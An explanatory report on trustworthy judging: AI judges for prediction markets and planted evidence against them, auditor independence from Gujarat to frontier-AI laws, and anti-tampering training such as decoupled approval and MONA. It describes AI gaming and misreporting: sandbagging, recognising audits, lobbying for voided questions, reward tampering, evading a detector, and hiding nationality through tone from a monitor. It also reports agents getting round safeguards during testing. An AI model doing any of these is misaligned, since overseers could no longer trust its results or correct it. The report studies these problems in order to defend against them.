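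In 24 of the markets, the required stake was larger than the combined stake of all UMA voters. These markets were less than 1% of the total, but they had the most money at risk relative to the available stake. They would have to go straight to the second tier.

The rewards are low partly because one or a few large voters often have enough stake to meet the requirement. Because so few voters can decide an outcome, the protocol relies on them having enough stake to lose, and on a second tier that takes it away if they cheat.

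The proof assumes that somebody appeals every false result and that the second tier always rules correctly. If false voters had only a 50% chance of losing their stake, the market in the example would need about $3 million instead of $1.5 million. If attackers controlled the second tier, no stake would be large enough. So the protocol still needs an independent resolver, but that resolver hears only the appeals and can examine each at length. The second tier also improves the voters' incentives, because they are paid to predict its ruling and not only the majority's. If it usually gets the facts right, voters can usually predict its ruling best by voting for the true outcome.

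### Questions without a clear answer

A penalty for false votes works only if the reviewer can tell which votes were false. In June 2026, a dispute held up a $345 million Polymarket contract on a peace deal with Iran. The rules required a "permanent" peace, and it was unclear whether an interim agreement qualified (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). More evidence about the agreement would not necessarily settle what "permanent" meant in the contract.

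A year earlier, traders had bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit before July. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which some news outlets called a suit. Token holders voted No, and angry traders accused them of manipulation, which UMA's co-founder denied. A contract on Venezuela's presidential election had a different problem, because its rules cited both "official information" and a "consensus of credible reporting". These indicated different winners after the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner and international observers alleged fraud.

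Better criteria prevent some of these disputes. Rahman and colleagues recommend stating what counts and what doesn't, which event takes precedence if two qualify, and what happens if no neutral source exists. A later contract on whether Trump and Putin would hug included a paragraph defining a hug. But there are always cases nobody foresaw. Polymarket can then publish a clarification, which must not change the basic intent of the question. A clarification can still change what a share is worth after people have bought it, and it disadvantages traders who miss it. Rahman and colleagues suggest announcing clarifications in advance, publishing them at a fixed time of day, and cancelling outstanding orders first.

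Metaculus administrators can decline to give a verdict. They resolve a question as "Ambiguous" when they cannot establish what happened, and as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but events have overturned an assumption behind the question. In both cases nobody gets a score. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers reasonably understood a question differently, scoring it would unfairly penalize one of them.

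Developers who train an AI forecaster could do the same by giving no reward for ambiguous questions, but the forecaster must not be able to influence which questions count as ambiguous. Suppose it gives a probability of 80% to each of ten events, and eight of them happen. Its average Brier loss is 0.16. If it persuades the resolver to void one of the two questions it got wrong, its average falls to 0.107, though its forecasts haven't improved. An agent that has to argue its case would therefore learn to claim ambiguity mainly on questions it got wrong.

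### AI judges fixed before trading opens

A language model could apply the criteria instead of staff or token holders. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposes this in the article from a16z crypto, part of a venture capital firm that has invested in Kalshi. Whoever creates a contract would choose the exact model version and prompt, and the sources the model may read, then record these choices on a blockchain, where nobody can change them. Traders could inspect them before betting. The model would later read the sources, and its answer would decide who got paid.

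Hall favors using a model as the judge because it owns no tokens and has placed no bets, so nobody can bribe it. He expects it to make mistakes but considers predictability more important than perfection, because traders who know which model will judge can allow for its tendencies when they set their prices.

But predictability also helps an attacker. Anyone can run a public model with a public prompt, so an attacker could draft a hundred false news stories, test each on the judge in private, and plant only the one that changes the verdict. The agents in *EdgeBench* similarly exploited their scorers by submitting many attempts and learning from the results. Keeping the prompt secret until settlement would make this testing harder, but it would also prevent traders from inspecting the prompt. If a contract runs for years, the company that hosts the model may also retire it before the outcome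 is known.

Rahman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chainlink, Polymarket's source for bitcoin prices, in which language models correctly resolved 89.3% of 1,660 past Polymarket questions. The models were more accurate on sports (99.7%) than on politics (84.3%).

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on harder cases, using 259 disputed Polymarket markets. They asked each model three times and took its majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA's final result in 89.6% of the markets, and the weakest model in 71.4%. These figures measure agreement with UMA, not accuracy, so a model that correctly rejected the false Yes in the mineral-deal market would have been marked wrong. The researchers also relied on instructions to stop the models from reading anything published after the decision, so a model that ignored the instructions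 could have found the answer in the news.

Wen, Zhou and Huang also asked models to predict from the rules alone which markets people would dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They take this to mean that disputes depend more on how events unfold than on the wording. Their interpretation fits the finding that over half of UMA's votes concerned proposals that came too early. With accuracy this low, a platform can't count on a model to pick out in advance the few contracts that need a human resolver.

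Kota tested whether several models judge better than one, using 1,189 resolved questions from Kalshi, 59% of which resolved No. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, received the same search results for each question.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Majority of three models | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by the models' stated confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after the models had read each other's arguments | 76.1% |
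| Only questions with a unanimous, confident answer (47% of the total) | 97.9% |

The models tended to get the same questions wrong. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time. The average correlation between the models' errors was about 0.6, so by the formula for copies of one forecaster, the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. If their errors had been independent, a majority of the three would have been right about 91% of the time.

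Debate made the results worse. Kota attributes this to models that were confidently wrong and whose arguments led the others to abandon correct answers. Similarly, AI overseers easily accepted false claims in the experiments by Smith and colleagues. If a panel of models is meant to catch errors, its members should probably vote before they see each other's reasoning.

Kota's most useful result is that agreement among the models shows which questions are safe to automate. A platform could accept the unanimous, confident answers and send the rest to people, since the models were right on only about 70% of those. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones would probably do better, but they may still share errors if they learn from similar texts. Even at 97.9% accuracy, about one automatic verdict in 47 would be wrong, so a platform would also want human review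 for any market with a lot of money at stake.

An attacker could also try to make the models agree on a wrong answer. All three models in Kota's test read the same search results, so one convincing false article could mislead them all, and because they agreed, the question wouldn't go to a person. Separate searches would help, unless they returned copies of the same article. Hall acknowledges that stories could be planted, especially in smaller outlets, and adds that someone with enough resources could try to corrupt a model's training data, though they would have to do it long before the contract existed. Rahman and colleagues warn more broadly that if AI systems write the news, trade on it and then settle the markets, an error could pass from one to the next without anybody checking it against real events.

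None of these tests included planted evidence, so they measure how well the judges do when nobody is trying to fool them. A platform could test how well a judge resists deception by running trial markets with small stakes and paying people to mislead it.

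## How do auditors stay independent of the organisations they judge?

A company that chooses its auditor, pays the fee and can hire another next year influences the audit without asking for anything, because auditors know which reports lose clients. Even if every auditor ignored this pressure, companies would still gradually move to the more lenient ones.

Suppose half of all auditors are strict and pass 10% of faulty companies, while the other half are lenient and pass 90%. A faulty company that passes keeps its auditor, and one that fails picks a new auditor at random for the following year. In the first year, strict and lenient auditors have equal numbers of faulty companies, and half the companies pass. By the fourth year, 85% of the faulty companies have a lenient auditor, and 78% pass. The pass rate eventually settles at 82%, although no auditor has changed their standards. If an authority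 assigned the auditors at random every year, the rate would stay at 50%.

### A field experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, so it concerns people rather than AI systems. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the air and waste water. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator.

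Under the old system, plants hired and paid their own auditors. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for a false report. But hardly anyone checked the reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

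The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
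3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice. Auditors knew the odds of such a backcheck but not which readings it would cover. The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they were not competing for the same clients.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

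Near the end of the second year, the researchers also backchecked a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the backchecks found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously good, while the backchecks found 19% in that range.

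Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform reduced such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Under the new system, auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, while the backchecks found 14% in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The same firms reported differently when their incentives changed, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

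Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. Almost all of this reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The dirtiest plants responded most because honest reports exposed them to the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases below one and a half times the limit. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain, because capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

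### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced the parts together because the sample was too small to test each one separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Two comparisons hint that the accuracy bonuses and the backchecks both helped. When the bonuses began, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, after falling throughout the first year. Towards the end of the experiment, auditors who had recently had a backcheck reported more accurately at plants in the old system, perhaps because they now expected backchecks there too. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main results.

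Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If auditors get a higher fee but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements. Backchecks alone leave auditors with a reason to seem lenient, since plants still decide whom to hire. This is plausible, and it suggests that copying only one part may achieve little.

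The experiment lasted only two years, and the people who did the backchecks might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but these estimates rest on strong assumptions.

Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that Gujarat later changed its scheme in response to the study. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) then issued national audit rules. They require random assignment and exclude auditors who have a financial interest in a project or have done other work for it. But they also let auditors accept work that a project's owner assigns, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Unless those guidelines prevent it, some owners may still be able to choose and pay their auditors.

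### Independence rules for AI audits

Developers of advanced AI usually choose their own outside assessors, much as the plants in Gujarat did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter system for the companies with the most capable models. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's claims about safety and security. They would examine the company as a whole, because they could learn little from a well-behaved public model about a riskier one that the company uses internally.

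Many of the proposed rules come from financial auditing. The fee must not depend on the findings, and an audit firm should not also sell the company consulting. People who move between auditors and developers should wait out a cooling-off period. The lead auditor may not directly own shares in the company, and everyone else on the audit must disclose any they own. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. An oversight body, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

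An audit firm should also avoid depending on one client for much of its income. In other fields, the usual threshold is 10% or 15% of annual fees. A firm whose clients all pay the same would need at least seven to stay under 15%, and ten to meet a 10% limit. Because there are few frontier AI developers, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of client.

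They concede that a fee that doesn't depend on the findings is not enough, because the auditor may still worry about losing the next contract. They therefore want the industry to move towards payment that doesn't come directly from the audited company, with progress by the end of 2026.

AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum recommends as a basis for contracts, already covers part of this. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. They also cite it in support of separating payment from results and letting evaluators choose their own methods. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't remove the conflict. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers beforehand that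 the audits were unreliable, and knowing this had not made the audits more honest.

Brundage and colleagues also define four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor relies on | Independence rules | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system from outside, some documents, and the company's own statements | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000–600,000 |
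| 2, moderate | Months | Internal records, staff interviews and partial access to the models' inner workings | Cooling-off periods, several sources of income, disclosed contract terms | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models, records and staff | Somebody other than the company pays | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Full access, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

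The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor at level 2 can catch carelessness and selective reporting but still assumes the company is not actively deceiving them. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026.

Independent payment is compulsory only at level 3, which seems too late. The obstacles to level 3 are mostly technical, such as keeping reliable records of everything a company does with its computers. But paying auditors from a common pool needs no new technology, and Gujarat did it for small and medium-sized factories. Developers could adopt it for level 1 audits now.

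### What developers do now

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that its members bring in outside assessors at the times and "depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". In practice, this leaves the timing and extent of an assessment to the developer. The Forum also says assessors should receive only the information they need. Its report presents this as a description of current and emerging practice, not as a standard.

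It lists three jobs for outsiders. They can check the developer's own tests, for example by repeating them. They can test the model with different methods. Or they can supply expertise the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons, and help design the developer's tests. The third job is closer to consulting than auditing. An assessor who helped design a test would be poorly placed to judge it later, and Brundage and colleagues would keep the two roles apart.

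The forum also accepts some assessments by a developer's own staff, if those staff are "sufficiently independent" of the team that ran the original tests. Brundage and colleagues consider internal auditors too dependent to give outsiders credible assurance. They add that outside assessors mostly work under confidential contracts, that the public sometimes doesn't learn who they are, and that developers can substantially influence whether the results are published. A developer that can prevent publication can release only the favourable reports, even if it has no influence over what assessors write.

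The forum lists sustainable funding as an unsolved problem. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay the assessors. Each large developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. By their figures, that would be $10 million to $50 million per company, enough for at most 10 to 50 level 2 audits. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

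A fund of this kind, like the pool in Gujarat, keeps an auditor's next fee from depending on what a particular report says. Rotation alone would probably not be enough, since Gujarat's three-year limit had not prevented false reports. A lenient auditor who had to leave one plant could expect to find work at others.

The weak point is the funding source. The Gujarat researchers raised the money themselves, so an unhappy plant could not withhold its share. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to provide the first contributions, but companies that give voluntarily can stop. A single developer would have little influence over the fund, but several together could threaten to close it. Compulsory contributions would remove that threat.

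### Which laws require an audit, and who picks the auditor?

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Each developer must hire its own auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This requirement begins on January 1, 2028, a year after most of the act takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

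Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act's audit requirement, which applies to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor must have suitable expertise and be free of specified conflicts of interest, and judges whether the company has substantially complied with the act. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

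These duties make it hard to hide a critical report, which is an improvement on current practice. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat, and publication cannot reveal a problem that the auditor left out. Illinois could check for such omissions by hiring a second auditor to repeat a random part of each audit. It might also be able to pay for the audits through a levy, since the act already makes large developers pay fees towards the cost of administering it.

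In September 2026, California passed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The laws regulate auditors more than they require audits. MLex (2026) calls them a first step towards the infrastructure for future requirements.

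From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that AB 1405 covers, and they may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft would also have barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law instead bans audits by anyone whose interests or relationships could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Auditors can apparently still seek a job with the company once the audit is over, and hoping for one may affect their report.

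Elsewhere the duties are weaker or less specific to frontier AI:

- Virginia has asked a state commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California bills.
- New York's law on frontier AI has no audit requirement, and neither does California's earlier law on the same subject.
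- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires independent assessment in some situations, as Koivula and Tlaie note.
- Vietnam requires audits and independent testing of high-risk AI systems before release, according to Cooley.

More requirements may follow. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed a plan for compulsory outside audits. The details of such a plan matter more than the endorsement, because a developer can support compulsory audits and still prefer to choose the auditor.

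### What independence costs

The people who know most about frontier AI have often worked for the companies that build it, and many still own shares in them. Most of these companies have been private, which makes it hard for former employees to sell their shares. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding all such experts could leave too few qualified auditors. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. The work is difficult even for experts. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains "notoriously difficult" to design tests that measure what assessors intend. An auditor with no ties to the developer may still use a poor test and honestly report that a dangerous system is safe.

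An example with invented figures shows the trade-off between experience and independence. An expert with ties to the company finds 80% of its serious faults but reports only half of those, so the public learns of 40%. An independent auditor with less experience finds 50% and reports 95% of those, so the public learns of 47.5%, which makes the independent auditor the slightly better choice. If the expert suppressed only a fifth of what they found, the public would learn of 64%, and the expert would be the better choice.

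Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which recent employees of a developer do narrow technical work for an independent lead auditor, who takes responsibility for the report. In the example, such an expert would find 80% of the faults and the lead auditor would report 95% of those, so 76% would reach the public. This works only if the expert tells the lead auditor everything. An expert who held back half the faults would reduce this to 38%, worse than using the inexperienced auditor alone. A second expert could repeat a random part of the work to deter this.

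Independence can also reduce an auditor's access. Developers have good reasons to protect their models and trade secrets, and they may share more with an assessor they know. Developers can also use access to influence the report, because an assessor who criticises them may get less access next time. A legal right to access would help, and the Illinois act includes rules on access, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds information without a good reason.

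A drawback of rotation is that each new auditor must spend time learning how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complicated fields such as financial auditing, it may be better to assign auditors for several years at a time. An AI developer is at least as complicated as a bank and changes faster. Randomly assigning an auditor for a single three-year term would allow time to learn the company's systems without giving the company any say in whether the auditor stays.

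Reputation, which some people would rely on instead, probably deters fraud that is likely to come out soon. It does less when the fault may stay hidden for years, or when clients prefer an auditor known for leniency. The Transparency Coalition points out that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, so auditors have a lot to lose. But Andersen had as much to lose before the scandal and approved the accounts anyway, which Koivula and Tlaie attribute to the millions it earned from Enron in consulting fees.

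### When the audited system recognises the audit

Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters for the visit and switch them off afterwards. An AI system may be able to do something similar without advance notice if it can recognise a test from the wording of a request or from its surroundings. It might behave better than usual, or it might do badly on purpose to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, so that the company does not apply the restrictions meant for more capable models. Even an auditor who is entirely independent of the company can then get the wrong answer, because the system has influenced the evidence.

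Suppose a system misbehaves in 10% of ordinary conversations but recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It misbehaves in only 0.5% of tests, so an auditor who runs 100 tests has a 61% chance of seeing no misbehaviour (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). If the system could not recognise tests, that chance would be about 1 in 38,000.

The closest equivalent to an unannounced backcheck is to examine what the system does in real use. In the example, a random sample of 100 ordinary conversations would contain about ten bad ones. The auditor would have to draw the sample from records that neither the developer nor the system can edit, and users' privacy would need protection. Auditors would still need tests to find dangerous abilities that ordinary users never ask the system to use, such as designing a weapon.

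Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to make tests harder to game. Auditors should run them where the developer cannot watch, and developers should promise not to train on the questions. Auditors can hide distinctive markers in the test material to check later whether a model has learned from it. They should also confirm that the model they tested is the one the public uses. These measures mainly stop the developer from preparing its model for the audit, and do less to stop a model from recognising a test it has never seen.

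For sandbagging, the paper recommends examining the model's internal activity, which is not part of a level 1 audit. This may help, but one such method did little better than chance in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues.

Auditors should store their questions and results on computers that the AI agent under test cannot reach. MLex reports that OpenAI's agents got around safeguards during cybersecurity testing and entered outside computer systems. An agent that can leave its test environment might also be able to reach the auditor's files. The incident is not evidence that the agents knew they were being evaluated or wanted to change the result.

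An auditor's tools could also compromise its independence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise records that are too sensitive for auditors to read directly. If the developer supplied the summarising model, the audited system or a closely related one would be producing evidence for its own audit. A model from another developer would be safer, provided that someone checked a random sample of its summaries against the original records.

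## How can long-horizon agents be trained on judgments they could influence?

An agent that works for months needs judgments along the way, because one verdict at the end reveals little about which of the agent's thousands of actions helped. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, survey 1,547 papers on long-running agents and find that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers increasingly score individual steps instead. But every extra judgment gives the agent another chance to influence a judge. Some training methods remove part of what the agent gains from that influence, and some of the rules that protect auditors might remove more.

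### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

In ordinary training on approval, the agent acts and a supervisor then rates the action. If the action tampers with the rating, the supervisor's rating of it is already corrupted. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes drawing two actions independently from the agent's policy at each step. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other. The algorithm then adjusts only the probability of the rated action.

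Suppose the supervisor would give honest work 0.6 and tampering 0.1, but carrying out the tampering turns all feedback to 1. Under ordinary approval, tampering earns 1 and honest work earns 0.6, so training favours tampering. Now suppose that the agent uses decoupled approval and makes both choices evenly at random. Feedback about honest work averages

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8,

and feedback about tampering averages

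0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55.

Tampering still inflates the feedback, but it inflates the feedback about honest work too, so training favours honest work.

The method's success depends on what the tampering does. The table gives the average feedback for three kinds of tampering, again with both choices made evenly at random.

| Effect of carrying out the tampering | Ordinary approval: honest work / tampering | Decoupled approval: honest work / tampering |
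|---|---|---|
| Sets all feedback to 1 | 0.60 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.55 |
| Adds 0.9 to all feedback | 0.60 / 1.00 | 1.05 / 0.55 |
| Sets feedback about tampering to 1, and leaves the rest alone | 0.60 / 1.00 | 0.60 / 0.55 |

Uesato and colleagues prove that decoupled approval works in the second case, where tampering shifts all feedback by the same amount. The shift cancels out, so the gap between the two options stays at 0.5, as in the supervisor's real opinion. In the first case, the gap shrinks as the agent tampers more. An agent that tampers 90% of the time receives average feedback of 0.96 and 0.91 for the two options, so it learns slowly, and one that always tampers learns nothing.

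The third case is the most worrying for human judges, because persuasion usually works this way. An agent that convinces a panel that a dubious shortcut is sound raises the rating of that shortcut alone. In the example, decoupled approval still favours honest work as long as the agent tampers less than about 56% of the time. Above that rate, training makes tampering more frequent. The paper acknowledges that its main assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suggests that the method may still work if the agent is unlikely enough to choose such a self-promoting action at every step.

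The researchers tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world in which the distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback. The agent can push or throw the blocks. Its task was to collect small apples worth 1 each and then a large one worth 10, which ended the round.

| Training method | Rounds with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
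| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, one step at a time | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came before decoupling, from having the agent seek approval only for its next action. Such an agent has no reason to walk over to the blocks, so it tampered mainly when it happened to pass them. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The last 6% was probably accidental, since the agent with unalterable rewards disturbed the blocks just as often.

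The detector caught all tampering by an agent that had trained without it. But the agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of rounds. Uesato and colleagues suggest that developers could instead use a detector only to decide whether to release a system.

These results depend on an unusually good supervisor. The approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so the approval reflected the long-term value of every action. A panel that rates a plan the agent did not follow has to imagine how the plan would have gone.

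### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

On a long task, an agent can also set up its influence over a judgment early and benefit later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, with no single step being enough. The paper's method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, is meant to remove the incentive for such strategies even when the overseer cannot detect them.

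An ordinary agent chooses its action at step t to maximise its reward over the whole task,

r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …,

where γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. An agent trained with MONA maximises only

r_I(t) + r_A(t).

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Only the forecast gives the agent a reason to take steps that help later, such as ordering supplies for an experiment, and it does so only if the overseer can see why those steps help.

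Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and the tests determine its second reward. Easy tests and thorough tests are both correct, so both earn 0.9. The program then earns 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, which gives 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, the program's reward doesn't count towards the choice of tests. Both kinds of test earn 0.9, so training does not push the agent towards easy ones.

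Farquhar and colleagues use the same kind of causal diagram as Everitt's team to prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to win over the overseer rating the current step. A research agent reviewed monthly could therefore gain by flattering the panel in its March plan, but not by acting in March to make the panel more lenient in June.

### Three experiments with MONA

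The first experiment closely resembled this example. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then a solution. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for how much of the problem they checked. With ordinary training, it wrote simple tests and programs that passed them but did badly on a separate, more thorough set. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better. The researchers had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer to leave it room to improve, and they think this may have affected what it learned.

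In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to pass on the nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh teacher and with more doubt for an English one. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

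In one run of this experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. So the monitor probably did not cause the concealment. The model may have hidden the information because it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third experiment was a small grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the round when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera's view with a box can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. Agents with a long horizon learned to do this, but agents trained with MONA did not. Adding random errors to the overseer's forecasts made the agent less reliable at the task, but some horizons still gave good results without tampering.

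All three tasks were simple, and the two with language models had only two steps. The results show that MONA can remove an incentive the researchers deliberately created, but not how it would perform over thousands of steps of real research.

### What the overseer may look at

MONA loses its protection if the overseer's approval depends on what the agent goes on to achieve. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the forecast with a simulation in which a fixed copy of the model read the rewritten application and made the decision. They then rewarded the rewrite based on the quality of that decision. The agent soon learned to convey the applicant's nationality to the copy through the tone of the rewrite.

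Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides whether to approve an action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task personally | The agent can learn only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful it would be if the agent continued | The agent can still make a bad action look useful |
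| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | Traders may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a trick |
| Finishes the task personally in a simulation and looks at the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing the trick |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | The agent can use any trick that works in the simulation |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | The agent has the same incentives as in ordinary training |

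They expect the second method to be right in many cases, because people can often recognise a good plan they could not have devised.

This advice is compatible with the evidence for judging in hindsight, where simulated outcomes made shopping chatbots more honest, because the two methods address different faults. A false promise about a television is a single step, so MONA does nothing to prevent it, but judging in hindsight exposes it. Hindsight worked there because the chatbot could not act after the conversation ended. If approval waits for results, an agent that can still act could use that time to influence the outcome or the person who will assess it.

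### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA learns only long-term plans whose value the overseer can foresee, so it misses good plans that the overseer wouldn't have approved. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In Go, this restriction would have no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, people often can't tell whether a baffling strategy is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the reward.

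The designers also have to choose the size of a step. An agent can carry out an entire scheme within a step that covers a month of work, but if each step is a single click, the overseer has far more to judge and may find it hard to see what each click is for. The paper recommends the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately.

In 2025, the researchers who proposed MONA did not recommend it for the systems of the time, since developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking. They advised improving monitoring first, except where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and the monitor is not fully reliable. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

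*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) revisits the grid world with the camera. In the original team's released data, a neural network trained normally cheated 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath confirmed these figures from the data but did not repeat that training run, so this is not an independent replication.

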